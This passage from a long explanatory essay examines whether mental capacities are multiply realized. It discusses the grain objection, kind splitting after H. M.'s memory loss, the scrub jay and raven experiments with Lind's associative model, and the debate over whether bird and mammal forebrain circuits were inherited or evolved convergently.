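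Their example is hunger in humans and octopuses. A coarse description might be: a state that makes an animal look for food and that passes once it has eaten. A finer one would add what the animal eats and how it looks for it. A hungry person may open the fridge, while a hungry octopus may leave its den and feel under rocks for crabs. The 1997 paper describes neither animal's brain, but it is easy to fill the gap. A fine description would pick out particular cells in the human hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, and cells in the octopus's own feeding lobes. A coarse one would mention only nervous activity that registers a shortage of food and sets off feeding. The number of realizations depends on which descriptions we combine:

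| Mental description | Neural description | Kinds of hunger | Kinds of neural state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Fine | 1 | 2 | One mental state with two realizers |
| Coarse | Coarse | 1 | 1 | One mental state with one realizer |
| Fine | Fine | 2 | 2 | Two mental states with one realizer each |
| Fine | Coarse | 2 | 1 | Two mental states with the same realizer |

Putnam's argument works only if the mind is described coarsely and the brain finely. Bechtel and Mundale accept either a coarse or a fine grain, as long as it is the same for both, and either choice matches mental kinds to neural kinds one to one.

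The coarse neural description above, however, covers both animals only because it says what the activity does, and functionalists identify hunger with that function. A purely structural description that covers both, such as "activity in neurons", also covers thirst and sight, so hunger can't be identical to what it describes. Figdor notes in a footnote that human and macaque brain areas also share the property of being smaller than a bread box. An identity theorist needs a neural kind that includes hunger in the octopus, excludes thirst, and isn't defined by its function. Biologists may yet find one, but choosing a coarse grain does not guarantee that it exists.

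Describing mental states finely avoids this problem by giving up the shared mental state. Bechtel and Mundale allow that one could go further and distinguish the mental states of two people, or of one person at two times. That would leave no general psychology of hunger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ned Block warned in 1978 that psychology would lose most of its generalizations if its kinds became narrow enough to match neural ones.

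It is also unclear what makes a mental and a neural description equally fine. In a blog post, *What is “the grain problem”?* (2007), Aizawa observed that psychological kinds nest inside one another. Vision, for example, includes colour vision, which includes colour vision based on three types of cone. He asked what the corresponding series is for brains. Pete Mandik, a former student of Bechtel's, proposed one. He matched seeing with neural processing beyond the retina, identifying an object by sight with processing in the object pathway, and identifying it by its colour with processing in V4, one area of that pathway. Aizawa replied that Bechtel and Mundale need a series that also covers octopuses, and that nobody had supplied one. Without an independent measure of grain, the only evidence that two descriptions are equally fine may be that their kinds pair one to one, which is what the argument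 was supposed to establish.

A closer look at brains can also reveal similarities. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different nervous systems, but the philosopher John Bickle points out that all three use the same chain of signalling molecules to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. By altering a single protein in this chain, experimenters have produced animals with normal short-term memory that cannot form long-term memories. The realizers differ in anatomy but share a molecular mechanism, whereas the grain objection would lead one to expect more differences at the finer level.

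Bechtel and Mundale also argue that judgements of sameness depend on their purpose. Someone who studies why animals forage at all may count human and octopus hunger as the same, while someone who studies how animals choose their food may count them as different. This seems right, but it weakens the charge that philosophers made a mistake. If the right grain depends on purpose, and psychologists and neuroscientists have different purposes, they will often use different grains. Fodor's economist, for example, can group wampum with dollar bills while knowing that one is made of shells and the other of paper.

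Weiskopf argues that describing minds more coarsely than brains can be justified if the coarse psychological kind has explanatory value. Answering the objection then requires evidence about each kind. If hungry people and hungry octopuses both took greater risks and accepted poorer food, that would be a good reason to study hunger as one state, however different their neurons. If they shared only a tendency to eat, "hunger" would be as loose a label as Bechtel and Mundale suspect.

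### When is it fair to split a mental kind?

Describing minds more finely sometimes means dividing one mental kind into several. This is called kind splitting when it is used to answer an alleged case of multiple realization, by arguing that the two creatures have different realizers because they have different capacities. Mallatt and Feinberg report that Polger and Shapiro split memory this way, into declarative memory, memory for skills, motor learning and associative learning. Mallatt and Feinberg themselves treat these as one kind because they all involve storage and recall. They add that animals competing in the same world need the same capacities to survive natural selection, since any lineage without memory would soon die out.

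Neither reason for treating memory as a single psychological kind is strong. A diary also allows storage and recall, so these features alone are not enough to make one. Selection may well require most animals to retain information, but they need not all do so in the same way. For example, a bee can return to a good patch of flowers without recalling its last visit as an event.

The case for splitting memory rests heavily on one patient. In 1953 surgeons treated the severe epilepsy of Henry Molaison, long known as H. M., by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterward he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events (declarative memory), but he could still learn new skills (procedural memory). Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, identifies the rule behind the usual inference: if something we took for a single kind turns out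 to have two distinct realizers, it is really two kinds.

Craver shows that this rule fails in general. Surgeons can remove one kidney and leave the other working, but we do not conclude that there are two kinds of blood filtering. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar reasoning to argue that the self is an illusion. One of his examples was a patient, DF, who could not recognize shapes by sight but could still put a letter through a slot, so recognizing objects and reaching for them must depend on different systems. Craver replies that a self, like a mouse, is a thing with many capacities, so we should expect it to contain many mechanisms. The rule is more plausible for activities such as remembering.

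Even for activities, Craver requires that the capacities have separate mechanisms and also differ either in what triggers them and what they are used for, or in how they evolved and developed. Declarative and procedural memory meet this condition. People acquire declarative memories by encountering facts and events, and use them in conversation and reminiscence, whereas they acquire skills by practice. Procedural memory also appears earlier in a child's development and in evolution, since even sea slugs have forms of it.

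A fair test of multiple realization needs some such condition. If different realizers were enough to split a kind, multiple realization would be impossible by definition, because every apparent case would become two capacities with one realizer each. A principled split needs evidence about the capacities themselves that researchers could collect without knowing what is inside the animal. The split between declarative and procedural memory meets this requirement, and Craver notes that researchers had drawn the distinction before they studied H. M. Couch observes that psychologists who learn of a neural difference tend to look for a functional one. That is a sensible way to find good splits, provided they are willing to leave the kind whole if they find no functional difference.

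Splitting memory into several kinds does weaken the comparison between bees and humans that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses to introduce multiple realizability. The human hippocampus is best known for its part in declarative memory, while much of the research on mushroom bodies concerns associative learning, such as linking a scent with nectar, which may not be the same capacity. But humans also learn by association, and some of that learning depends on the cerebellum and the amygdala, which bees do not have. Associative learning is therefore a better candidate for multiple realization than memory in general. Polger and Shapiro divided memory into several kinds in 2016, but Polger still described memory as "probably multiply realizable" in his 2024 entry for the encyclopedia.

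## How can two species be shown to share a cognitive capacity?

Multiple realization requires two kinds of creature to share one capacity, and the usual evidence for this is that both species pass the same test. This evidence is weaker than it looks because several cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call the "many-to-one mapping problem" in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. Two pupils may both get full marks on a times-table test, one by calculating and the other by reciting the table from memory. Asking them for 17 × 14 would probably show which one can calculate. Two well-known experiments with members of the crow family show how hard it is to find an equivalent question for an animal.

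### Jays that remember their food stores

Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past, such as yesterday's dinner. The psychologist Endel Tulving originally defined it by its contents, which are dated events and their relations in time and space. He later added that the person must consciously re-experience the event. Animals can't report re-experiencing anything, so researchers have tested whether they remember what happened, where and when.

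In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested the memory of scrub jays, North American birds that hide surplus food and dig it up later. The jays prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms rot. Each bird hid one food in one half of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other half. It could search both halves four hours later. Depending on which food the bird hid first, the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours. In training, the birds learned that the worms buried for 124 hours had gone bad. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds couldn't see or smell where the food had been.

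The analysis included the five birds in this group that hid both foods. Four searched the worm side first when the worms would have been 4 hours old, and all five searched the peanut side first when the worms would have been 124 hours old.

Clayton and Dickinson tested whether the jays had forgotten the worms sooner than the peanuts. They gave another group fresh worms at every recovery in training, so these birds never learned that worms rot. All of them searched the worm side first even after 124 hours. The jays could not have gone by how familiar a tray was either, because they had hidden both foods in the same tray, as the 2026 review *Time in mind* also points out.

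The age of the food is the important part of the result. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that simple association explains a rat's knowledge of what is where when it learns to press the left lever for water and the right one for food. The jays also used time flexibly. According to *Why might animals remember?*, they changed where they searched after discovering that a food decayed at an unexpected rate, and they could learn the reverse rule, that worms were worth digging up only after a long wait.

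Clayton and Dickinson called this ability "episodic-like" because no behaviour reveals whether a jay relives hiding a worm. People can know what happened, where and when without remembering it, as most of us know the facts of our own birth, and a jay might know about its worms in the same way. Clayton and her colleagues later added further criteria, listed in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*: the animal must combine the three kinds of information into a single representation and be able to use the information in ways that were not fixed when it was stored.

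Researchers can easily conclude that an animal remembers what, where and when something happened even if it does not. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* describes apes that found hidden rewards by learning to associate particular locations with food, not by solving the problem as the experimenters intended. If researchers had counted only the rewards found, they would have grouped the chimpanzees with the jays.

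### Ravens that keep a tool for later

Jays that store food for the next morning might have only a specialized skill for storing food, not a general ability to plan. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), therefore tested ravens on using tools and trading with people, neither of which ravens normally do in the wild.

The five ravens first learned that a stone of the right size opened a box containing food, and that a human trader would give them food for a particular token. Later, with neither the box nor the trader present, an experimenter offered them a tray holding the stone or the token along with three useless objects. The box or the trader appeared after a delay. In some tests the tray also held a small piece of food, which the bird could eat at once only if it gave up the useful object. Four birds took part in each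 condition at the start, and one left the stone tests after she worked out how to open the box without a stone.

| Delay | Small food reward on the tray? | Trials in which ravens chose the stone | Choices of the token | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 | 25% |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 | 25% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 | 20% |
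| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 20% |

Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan as flexibly as great apes and that the ability evolved separately in the two lineages. They emphasized that the birds chose the useful object on all eight first trials, before they could have learned that keeping it led to a reward. They also argued that the birds took time into account, because they gave up the small reward more often when the larger one would come sooner.

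Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a learner unable to imagine the future would produce much the same pattern. His explanation relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. For example, a rabbit that has often heard a click just before being fed will work to hear the click.

Lind's model stores two kinds of number. One, v, is the value of performing a certain action in a certain situation. The other, w, is the learned value of the situation itself. When an action leads from one situation to the next, both numbers change:

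Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new situation, w′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. The large food reward had an inborn value of 6. If we ignore the small cost that Lind attached to each action, the first successful trade raises the learned value of the waiting trader from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the next trade, picking up the token leads to the waiting trader, whose learned value is now 1.2, so the token gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With more trades, the value of the token and the value of picking it up both approach 6.

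In the model, a bird chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^v, and the small reward was worth 2. If the only options were the token and the small reward, a fully trained bird would take the token with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e²), or about 98%. Without w, picking up the token never gains value, because food never follows it immediately, and the probability falls to e⁰/(e⁰ + e²), or about 12%. This is why Lind's simpler version, which learned only from immediate rewards, failed to reproduce the ravens' behaviour.

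The argument from first trials does not count against the full model, because the token had already gained value through 35 rewarded trades before the first token test. The model also reproduced the dip in performance when the tray held food and the near-perfect scores when there was no delay. But simulated ravens chose the stone less often than real ones did, and they chose the small reward over the token less often.

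Lind showed that this experiment can't settle whether ravens can plan. A better test would make the stone useless after training, for example by letting a raven watch someone dismantle the box before offering it the stone. In Lind's model, the stone keeps the value it gained from past rewards, so the raven should still take it, but a raven that was planning to use the box should leave it.

If Lind is right, ravens and apes may still share a capacity. He used the same settings to simulate an earlier experiment with orangutans and bonobos, and the model reproduced the apes' lower scores, which he attributed partly to less training. But the shared capacity would be a form of learning that most vertebrates have and that ravens and apes probably inherited from their common ancestor. The ravens had looked like a promising case of multiple realization because the capacity seemed to be a planning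 ability that evolved twice.

### Morgan's canon

Many psychologists would favour Lind's explanation by default because of Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's own example was his terrier Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony discover this by accident and slowly get better at it, but a visitor who saw only the finished skill might have thought that the dog understood latches.

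The story of Tony is persuasive because Morgan had seen how the dog learned. The canon is meant to apply even without such evidence, and critics doubt that it should. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued in 2008 that researchers should drop it and refuse to endorse any explanation, high or low, that the evidence does not favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* makes a related point about calling associative learning the "null hypothesis". A statistical null hypothesis has a special status because of how experiments and statistical tests work, but associative learning is a rival theory about the animal and needs evidence of its own.

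The canon is also hard to apply consistently. Lind complains that researchers often rule out only the simplest kinds of associative learning and then claim to have ruled out all of them. Others apply it to animals but not to people, so they will find a difference between the species whether or not there is one. Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, describes an exception. Robert Epstein explained apparent flashes of insight in pigeons by association, then used the same approach to explain how humans behave in a classic test of insight.

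### Comparing mistakes

Taylor and colleagues recommend looking for the signature of a process, meaning the pattern of errors, limits and biases it produces. Two processes that solve the same problems often fail on different ones.

Category learning provides a clear example. Two tasks can use the same set of striped discs, which differ in the width and tilt of their stripes. On a graph with width on the horizontal axis and tilt on the vertical axis, the discs are points that evenly fill a circle. In one task, a vertical line through the centre separates the categories, so narrow stripes belong to category A and wide stripes to category B. In the other task, the line runs diagonally, at 45 degrees, so the learner has to combine width and tilt. The tasks are otherwise identical, since turning the line changes neither the size of the categories nor how closely the discs resemble one another.

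A learner that looks for a rule about a single feature can get every disc right in the first task. In the diagonal task, the best rule of this kind misclassifies every disc between the vertical line and the diagonal one. These discs fill two wedges of 45 degrees each, a quarter of the circle, so the learner can score at most 75%. A learner that judges each disc by its overall similarity to earlier ones should find the two tasks equally hard.

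In 2011, J. David Smith and colleagues reported that pigeons learned a pair of matched tasks like these equally quickly and to the same accuracy. Humans and monkeys learn the single-feature task much faster than the other. If researchers had used only the single-feature task and trained the pigeons for long enough, a pigeon and a person might each have scored 90%. That would have looked like one capacity in two very different brains, even though the pigeon had probably learned the categories differently.

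Shared mistakes can also be evidence of a shared process. Training rewards correct answers however an animal reaches them, but it doesn't usually reward a particular error. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, argues that pigeons and humans show several similar biases, which is more informative than a list of tests that both can pass.

Two species may show different signatures even when they use the same process. Pigeons, for example, may see stripes differently from people or care less about the reward. Individuals within a species may also differ. *More than one way to see it*, which reports tests of birds on visual patterns, warns against comparing species before checking whether their members behave consistently.

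Signatures are also difficult to use in looking for multiple realization because almost any difference in mechanism will affect some error or reaction time if the measurements are fine enough. Requiring a match in every detail would therefore make kind splitting automatic, so researchers need to decide beforehand which errors characterize the capacity. For the striped discs, the relative difficulty of the two tasks is what matters, and pigeons could be slower than people at both.

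### Small samples and repeated experiments

The raven study had five birds, and the 1998 jay study analysed 17 in three groups. Testing each bird many times reliably shows what that bird does, but gives little information about how much individuals of the species vary.

Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, report a new version of the jay experiment, using data from 2013 and 2014. They added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. A jay that had forgotten its stores should search all four trays equally, whereas one that remembered which food was still good should go to the tray where it had hidden that food. The delays were 4 and 76 hours, and pine nuts replaced peanuts. Only four of the 11 birds completed both tests, mostly because the others would not hide both foods or stopped hiding food.

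After 4 hours, all four birds went first to the worm tray, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. After 76 hours, one went first to the pine nuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays, roughly as expected if they were guessing. Over the whole session the birds did search the nut tray most after the long delay, but the shift between trays was not statistically significant. With so few birds, one of the tests could not have reached significance whatever the birds did. Worsfold and colleagues think the results strengthen confidence in the earlier findings. The results do support memory for where the worms were, but they are weak evidence that the jays took the age of the food into account, which was the most important part of the 1998 result.

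A repeated experiment can also succeed where the first one failed. An earlier study had suggested that great apes could not save an object to exchange for food later. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans could do so, but adds that they may have chosen the object only because it had brought them many rewards. Lind explains the ravens' results in the same way. Boyle (2021), in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition*, argues that replications in this field can often be interpreted in several ways because so much of the theory is unsettled.

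Larger samples help only if the tests measure what researchers think they do. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes a study that gave 200 pheasant chicks three foraging problems. Chicks that did well on one did not consistently do well on the others, and the differences between chicks seemed to reflect motivation more than ability. Tests of self-control may measure different processes, because some researchers use the term for giving up a small reward to get a larger one, as the ravens did, and others use it for holding back a response.

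### What makes two capacities the same?

Even if all the experiments had worked perfectly, researchers could still disagree about whether jays have episodic memory, because they could disagree about what counts as having it. Boyle notes that in such disputes, sceptics tend to point to a difference between the animal and humans, optimists tend to reply that the sceptics have defined the capacity too narrowly, and neither side tends to be able to say what would settle the matter.

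Boyle suggests asking whether the two species' capacities belong to the same kind. Boyle's kinds, like Weiskopf's, are categories that scientists need for their work, and these can vary between fields. For example, the brown bears of Alaska's ABC Islands are descended from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either. Geneticists can count them as polar bears, but ecologists can't, because they don't live as polar bears do. Both are right, because they are classifying the bears for different purposes.

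A medical researcher studying memory loss, for example, might need a category whose members share a mechanism, and the jays would belong to it only if their memory worked like ours. A biologist studying why this kind of memory evolves might instead group animals by the problems they face, such as keeping track of food that spoils. The jays could belong to that group whatever their brains were like.

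On Boyle's account, the first premise of the argument for multiple realizability may hold in one field and fail in another. If a field classifies capacities by mechanism, an animal with a relevantly different realizer will usually fall outside the category, which leaves little room for multiple realization. Classifying capacities by the evolutionary problem they solve leaves plenty of room, but an identity theorist can object that the resulting categories group the causes of mental states rather than the states themselves. Defenders of the premise therefore have to say which science's categories they mean and show that those categories are psychological.

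Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, objects to using humans as the standard. Biologists don't treat the cat's skull as the standard and other skulls as incomplete versions of it, but Tulving treated human memory this way when he held that other species lack episodic memory in its "full-fledged" form. Biologists distinguish a character, a trait they can trace across species, from its form in any one species. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are the same character, despite their different shapes and uses. Similarly, human episodic memory would be one form of a character, and researchers would ask whether the jay's memory is another.

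Figdor rejects the idea that a mental capacity is independent of what it is made of, because behaviour and bodily structures evolve together. Two abilities that look alike may be different biological traits, so an octopus may perform like a mammal without sharing the mammal's capacity. This makes the first premise, that two species share a capacity, harder to establish from behaviour.

But her account still allows for multiple realization, because traits at different levels can have different histories. Flies and mammals inherited the same gene, *Pax-6*, which helps to build their eyes, although the eyes themselves are not homologous. In the same way, two species could inherit a capacity while the structures behind it diverged. The jays may not be an example, since birds' memory for food stores depends on the hippocampus, as human episodic memory does. A stronger example would be an inherited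 capacity that relies on parts of the brain that have since diverged in birds and mammals.

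## Are the forebrains of birds and mammals built differently in ways that matter?

The common ancestor of birds and mammals could already see, but mammals analyse what they see mainly in the neocortex, and most birds do so mainly in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). The two structures look very different. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, neuroanatomists a century ago saw only featureless balls of neurons in the bird forebrain and thought much of bird behaviour was reflex. Since the 1960s, researchers have known that those neurons form circuits resembling the ones in the neocortex. They still disagree about how close the resemblance is and how it arose.

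### From the eye to the output neurons

In most mammals, signals from the eye travel to the thalamus, a group of relay stations deep in the brain, and from there to the visual part of the neocortex. Neurons in layer 4 receive the signals and pass them to neurons in layers 2 and 3, which combine them with signals from elsewhere in the cortex. Neurons in layers 5 and 6 then send the result out of the cortex, for instance to the brainstem.

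Birds have a similar route from the thalamus to the Wulst, a bulge along the top of the forebrain. Straight, Gignac and Kuenzel (2024) note in *A histological and diceCT-derived 3D reconstruction of the avian visual thalamofugal pathway* that this route is often the less important one in most birds. The main route runs from the eye to the midbrain, then through another part of the thalamus to the DVR. Auditory signals also reach the DVR through the thalamus, entering at an area called field L.

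Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, match the parts of the three visual circuits by the job they do. (Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles.)

| Job | Neocortex | DVR | Wulst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated hyperpallium |
| Combine signals within the pallium | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium and mesopallium | Intermediate and densocellular hyperpallium |
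| Send signals out of the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical hyperpallium |

The parts of the DVR are clusters of cells, while those of the Wulst are bands that look more like cortex, but the likeness is partly superficial. *From sauropsids to mammals and back* points out that the bands run in the same direction as the fibres that guide young neurons outwards in the embryo, whereas the layers of the neocortex run across those fibres.

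### Karten's claim about cells and connections

Harvey Karten, then a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mapped the circuits of the pigeon brain in the 1960s. In 1969 he concluded that the DVR and the Wulst contain sensory cells and circuits directly comparable to those of the neocortex, that these do similar or even identical work, and that birds and mammals inherited the circuits from their common ancestor. The circuits could be this similar even if birds and mammals had evolved them independently.

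Polger and Shapiro, in *Bird Brains*, use Karten's work to argue that birds are not a case of multiple realization. They provisionally grant that birds and mammals have the same capacity for hearing, and ask whether their brains differ in a relevant way. The neurons that process sound look much alike in the two groups and connect in nearly the same pattern. Since neurons and circuits are the working parts of a brain, they conclude that it doesn't matter whether the neurons lie in layers or in clusters. Similarly, two radios with the same circuit diagram work the same way even if one has its parts neatly stacked and the other has them spread over a workbench. Under Polger and Shapiro's four conditions, the difference in layout is ordinary variation within one kind.

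This is a good argument about layout. But it depends on the two circuit diagrams being the same, and Karten's evidence established this only for the main cell types and connections.

### Mallatt and Feinberg's reply

Mallatt and Feinberg argue that birds do satisfy the four conditions. They first point out that the areas for sight, hearing and touch are arranged differently in birds and mammals. The areas for high-level cognition also lie at opposite ends of the pallium, with the prefrontal cortex at the front in mammals and its counterpart in birds, the nidopallium caudolaterale, at the back. Polger and Shapiro can set these differences aside as layout, so Mallatt and Feinberg's reply depends on their claims about the wiring.

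They accept that birds and mammals inherited a basic circuit of three kinds of neuron, one for each job in the table. But they compare this circuit to a reflex arc and consider it too simple to explain problem-solving, memory for events or conscious perception on its own. Their evidence is that lampreys, jawless fish with tiny brains, have the same basic circuit in the pallium but none of the higher capacities that birds and mammals share.

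That much seems right, but it doesn't follow that birds and mammals differ in whatever else the capacities require. Both might have added the same things to the basic circuit, such as many more copies of it and long connections between the copies. Mallatt and Feinberg have also changed the example, since Polger and Shapiro were discussing hearing. Birds and mammals could share a realizer for hearing even if they had different ones for solving problems.

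Biologists also disagree about how old the circuit is. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections of the neocortex back to the earliest vertebrates, which fits the lamprey evidence. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reply that nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and that later research did not confirm an early report of one in bony fish. If lampreys, birds and mammals all inherited the circuit, amphibians presumably lost it.

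Mallatt and Feinberg then compare the circuits in more detail and report two differences. In birds, the neurons that combine signals send more feedback to the other two kinds, especially to the input neurons. The input neurons of the DVR also connect directly to the striatum, a structure below the pallium that helps select movements. Birds use sensory signals from the pallium to the striatum more than mammals do, and Mallatt and Feinberg suggest that these signals help birds choose actions that suit the situation.

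Feedback in bird and mammal forebrains may differ only in degree. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, used viruses to trace the connections between a pigeon's entopallium and part of its mesopallium. The connections ran both ways, but those leading forward from the entopallium dominated. The neocortex also has feedback connections, so anyone who thinks the difference matters would have to show that the bird's feedback does a different job.

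The link to the striatum is a better candidate because it gives the signals an additional way out of the circuit. But Polger and Shapiro's third condition requires the difference to contribute to the shared capacity. If the link helps a bird act on what it sees, it may be part of how birds select actions rather than how they see. Researchers could test this by silencing the link in a pigeon trained to tell two patterns apart. If the bird could still distinguish them but was slower to choose a response, the link would not be part of the realizer of sight. Mallatt and Feinberg say only that the differences "could" produce the shared capacities and are "probably" not trivial.

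### Columns in the bird forebrain

The DVR is more orderly than the word "cluster" suggests. In the neocortex, some fibres run inwards from the surface and connect the layers, forming columns in which much the same small circuit repeats. Other fibres run along the sheet and connect the columns. In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the sensory areas of the bird forebrain, with layers, columns, horizontal and vertical fibres, and a repeating circuit. *Conscious birds* explains that they used polarized light to map the direction of nerve fibres in three dimensions, and tracers to follow local connections. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that the circuits are very similar in the DVR and the Wulst, and that long fibres connect the columns to areas involved in memory, planning and movement.

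For sight and hearing, this strengthens Polger and Shapiro's case. The similarity extends beyond three kinds of neuron to the organization of whole sensory areas, which is part of what Mallatt and Feinberg thought the basic circuit lacked. But Stacho and colleagues found this arrangement only in the sensory areas. In mammals, the layers and columns are fairly uniform across the neocortex, including the areas that serve planning and decisions. The corresponding areas in birds are organized differently. The anatomical match is therefore weakest for the higher capacities that interest Mallatt and Feinberg most.

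Mallatt and Feinberg knew about the columns and the crossing fibres when they wrote their reply. They discounted both because today's reptiles lack them, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them separately.

### How the circuits develop

The Spanish anatomist Luis Puelles had already challenged Karten's claim about ancestry with evidence from embryology. He compared embryos at successive stages and found that the neocortex and the DVR develop from different parts of the embryonic pallium. In mammals, the part that produces most of the DVR in birds mainly produces the amygdala and the piriform cortex, which processes smells. Puelles concluded that the neocortex and the DVR had evolved independently. For decades, one camp continued to compare adult circuits while the other compared embryos.

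In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that combined the two approaches or added new ones. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues examined when and where the neurons of each circuit form. They injected chick and gecko embryos with a chemical label that cells take up when they copy their DNA before dividing. Neurons that formed soon after the injection kept the label, so the researchers could later see where those neurons had settled. They then compared the results with the sequence of neuron formation in mice.

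In mice, output neurons in the deep layers form before the input neurons of layer 4, and the neurons of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's DVR, the input neurons of the entopallium form first. In its Wulst, the time at which a neuron forms does not predict its role, since neurons labelled in the middle of the period and those labelled late both settled in all three parts of the circuit. The gecko's DVR follows the same order as the chick's, but its three-layered cortex probably starts with output neurons, as the mouse's does. The gecko results come from only eight embryos. A single stem cell in a mammal can produce every type of neuron in the cortical circuit, whereas the chick's DVR needs at least two stem cells in different places.

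Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also sequenced RNA from neurons that had formed early, to see which genes each cell was using. They pooled the chick and mouse cells and used a program to group them by similarity. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, fell into six groups, and in four of these more than 85% of the cells came from one species. Inhibitory neurons, which make firing less likely, fell into four groups, each with a good mix of chick and mouse cells.

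Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged, but acknowledge that their methods can't rule out a common origin. They assume that an inherited circuit will keep developing in the same way. They describe an alternative, in which the ancestor already had the circuit and selection preserved it while its development changed, but they find convergence the simpler explanation. One of their results suggests caution about timing, because it shows that circuits in the same structure of the same bird can develop on different schedules. Most neurons in the chick's auditory field L form late, but the input neurons of its visual circuit form early.

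### Which types of neuron match?

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues catalogued 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens by which genes were active, and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse. Several types of excitatory neuron in the hippocampus did too, but most excitatory types elsewhere in the pallium had diverged.

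Some neurons most closely matched types that Karten's scheme does not predict. Under his scheme, the input neurons in the main sensory areas of the DVR should resemble those in layer 4, but they were most like neurons that receive smell signals in the mouse's piriform cortex. Earlier support for Karten had come partly from single genes. For example, *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* notes that the auditory input neurons of zebra finches use the gene *Rorβ*, as layer 4 neurons do. The chicken's input neurons also use this gene, but when many genes are compared, layer 4 neurons are not their closest match. Similarly, neurons in the mesopallium function like those in layers 2 and 3, but many resemble neurons from the deepest layers.

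The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), compared enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene, often only in certain types of cell. The researchers trained neural networks on human, mouse and chicken DNA to predict which type of cell a likely enhancer is active in, then gave the networks DNA from the other species. A network trained on mice could usually identify the chicken's inhibitory and non-neuronal cells. For excitatory neurons, one chicken type tended to match several mouse types and vice versa. Neurons in the mesopallium again best matched those in the deepest layers, while neurons in the nidopallium and hyperpallium best matched those in the upper layers and the piriform cortex.

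Hecker and colleagues tested two of these matches in living mice. They attached each chicken enhancer to a gene for a fluorescent protein and used a virus to carry both into the mouse's brain. An enhancer from the nidopallium and hyperpallium lit up neurons in layers 2 and 3 and in the piriform cortex, as predicted. One from the mesopallium lit up the deep layers only faintly and produced a stronger signal in the hippocampus and thalamus, which may be a side effect of the virus. Birds and mammals therefore still use some of the same genetic controls, even where their excitatory neurons have diverged.

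Experts disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles had been right. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, thought Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's view better, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on development, thought both had been right. The disagreement is easier to understand because the studies affect two of Karten's claims differently. They leave his claim that the circuits are alike largely intact, but they count against his claim that birds and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor.

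Later work suggests that the common ancestor had the main regions of the pallium, though perhaps not the finished circuits. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a September 2026 study of turtles and geckos, concludes that this ancestor probably had all the pallium's subdivisions, which then changed separately in each lineage.

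### Does it matter where the likeness came from?

Even if birds and mammals evolved their sensory circuits separately, this would not make them a case of multiple realization, because the identity theory is about what a mental state is, not how creatures came to have it. Water that forms when hydrogen burns and water from a melting comet are both H2O. Likewise, if two lineages evolved the same circuit, sight would have the same realizer in both, though it evolved twice.

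Mallatt and Feinberg therefore had no good reason to discount the columns and crossing fibres. They did so because they took Karten, Polger and Shapiro to hold that only inherited similarities could support an identity theory. But the argument in *Bird Brains* does not require the similarities to be inherited. Polger and Shapiro first argue that the circuits are of one kind because their cells and connections match, and only then mention evidence of common ancestry as further support.

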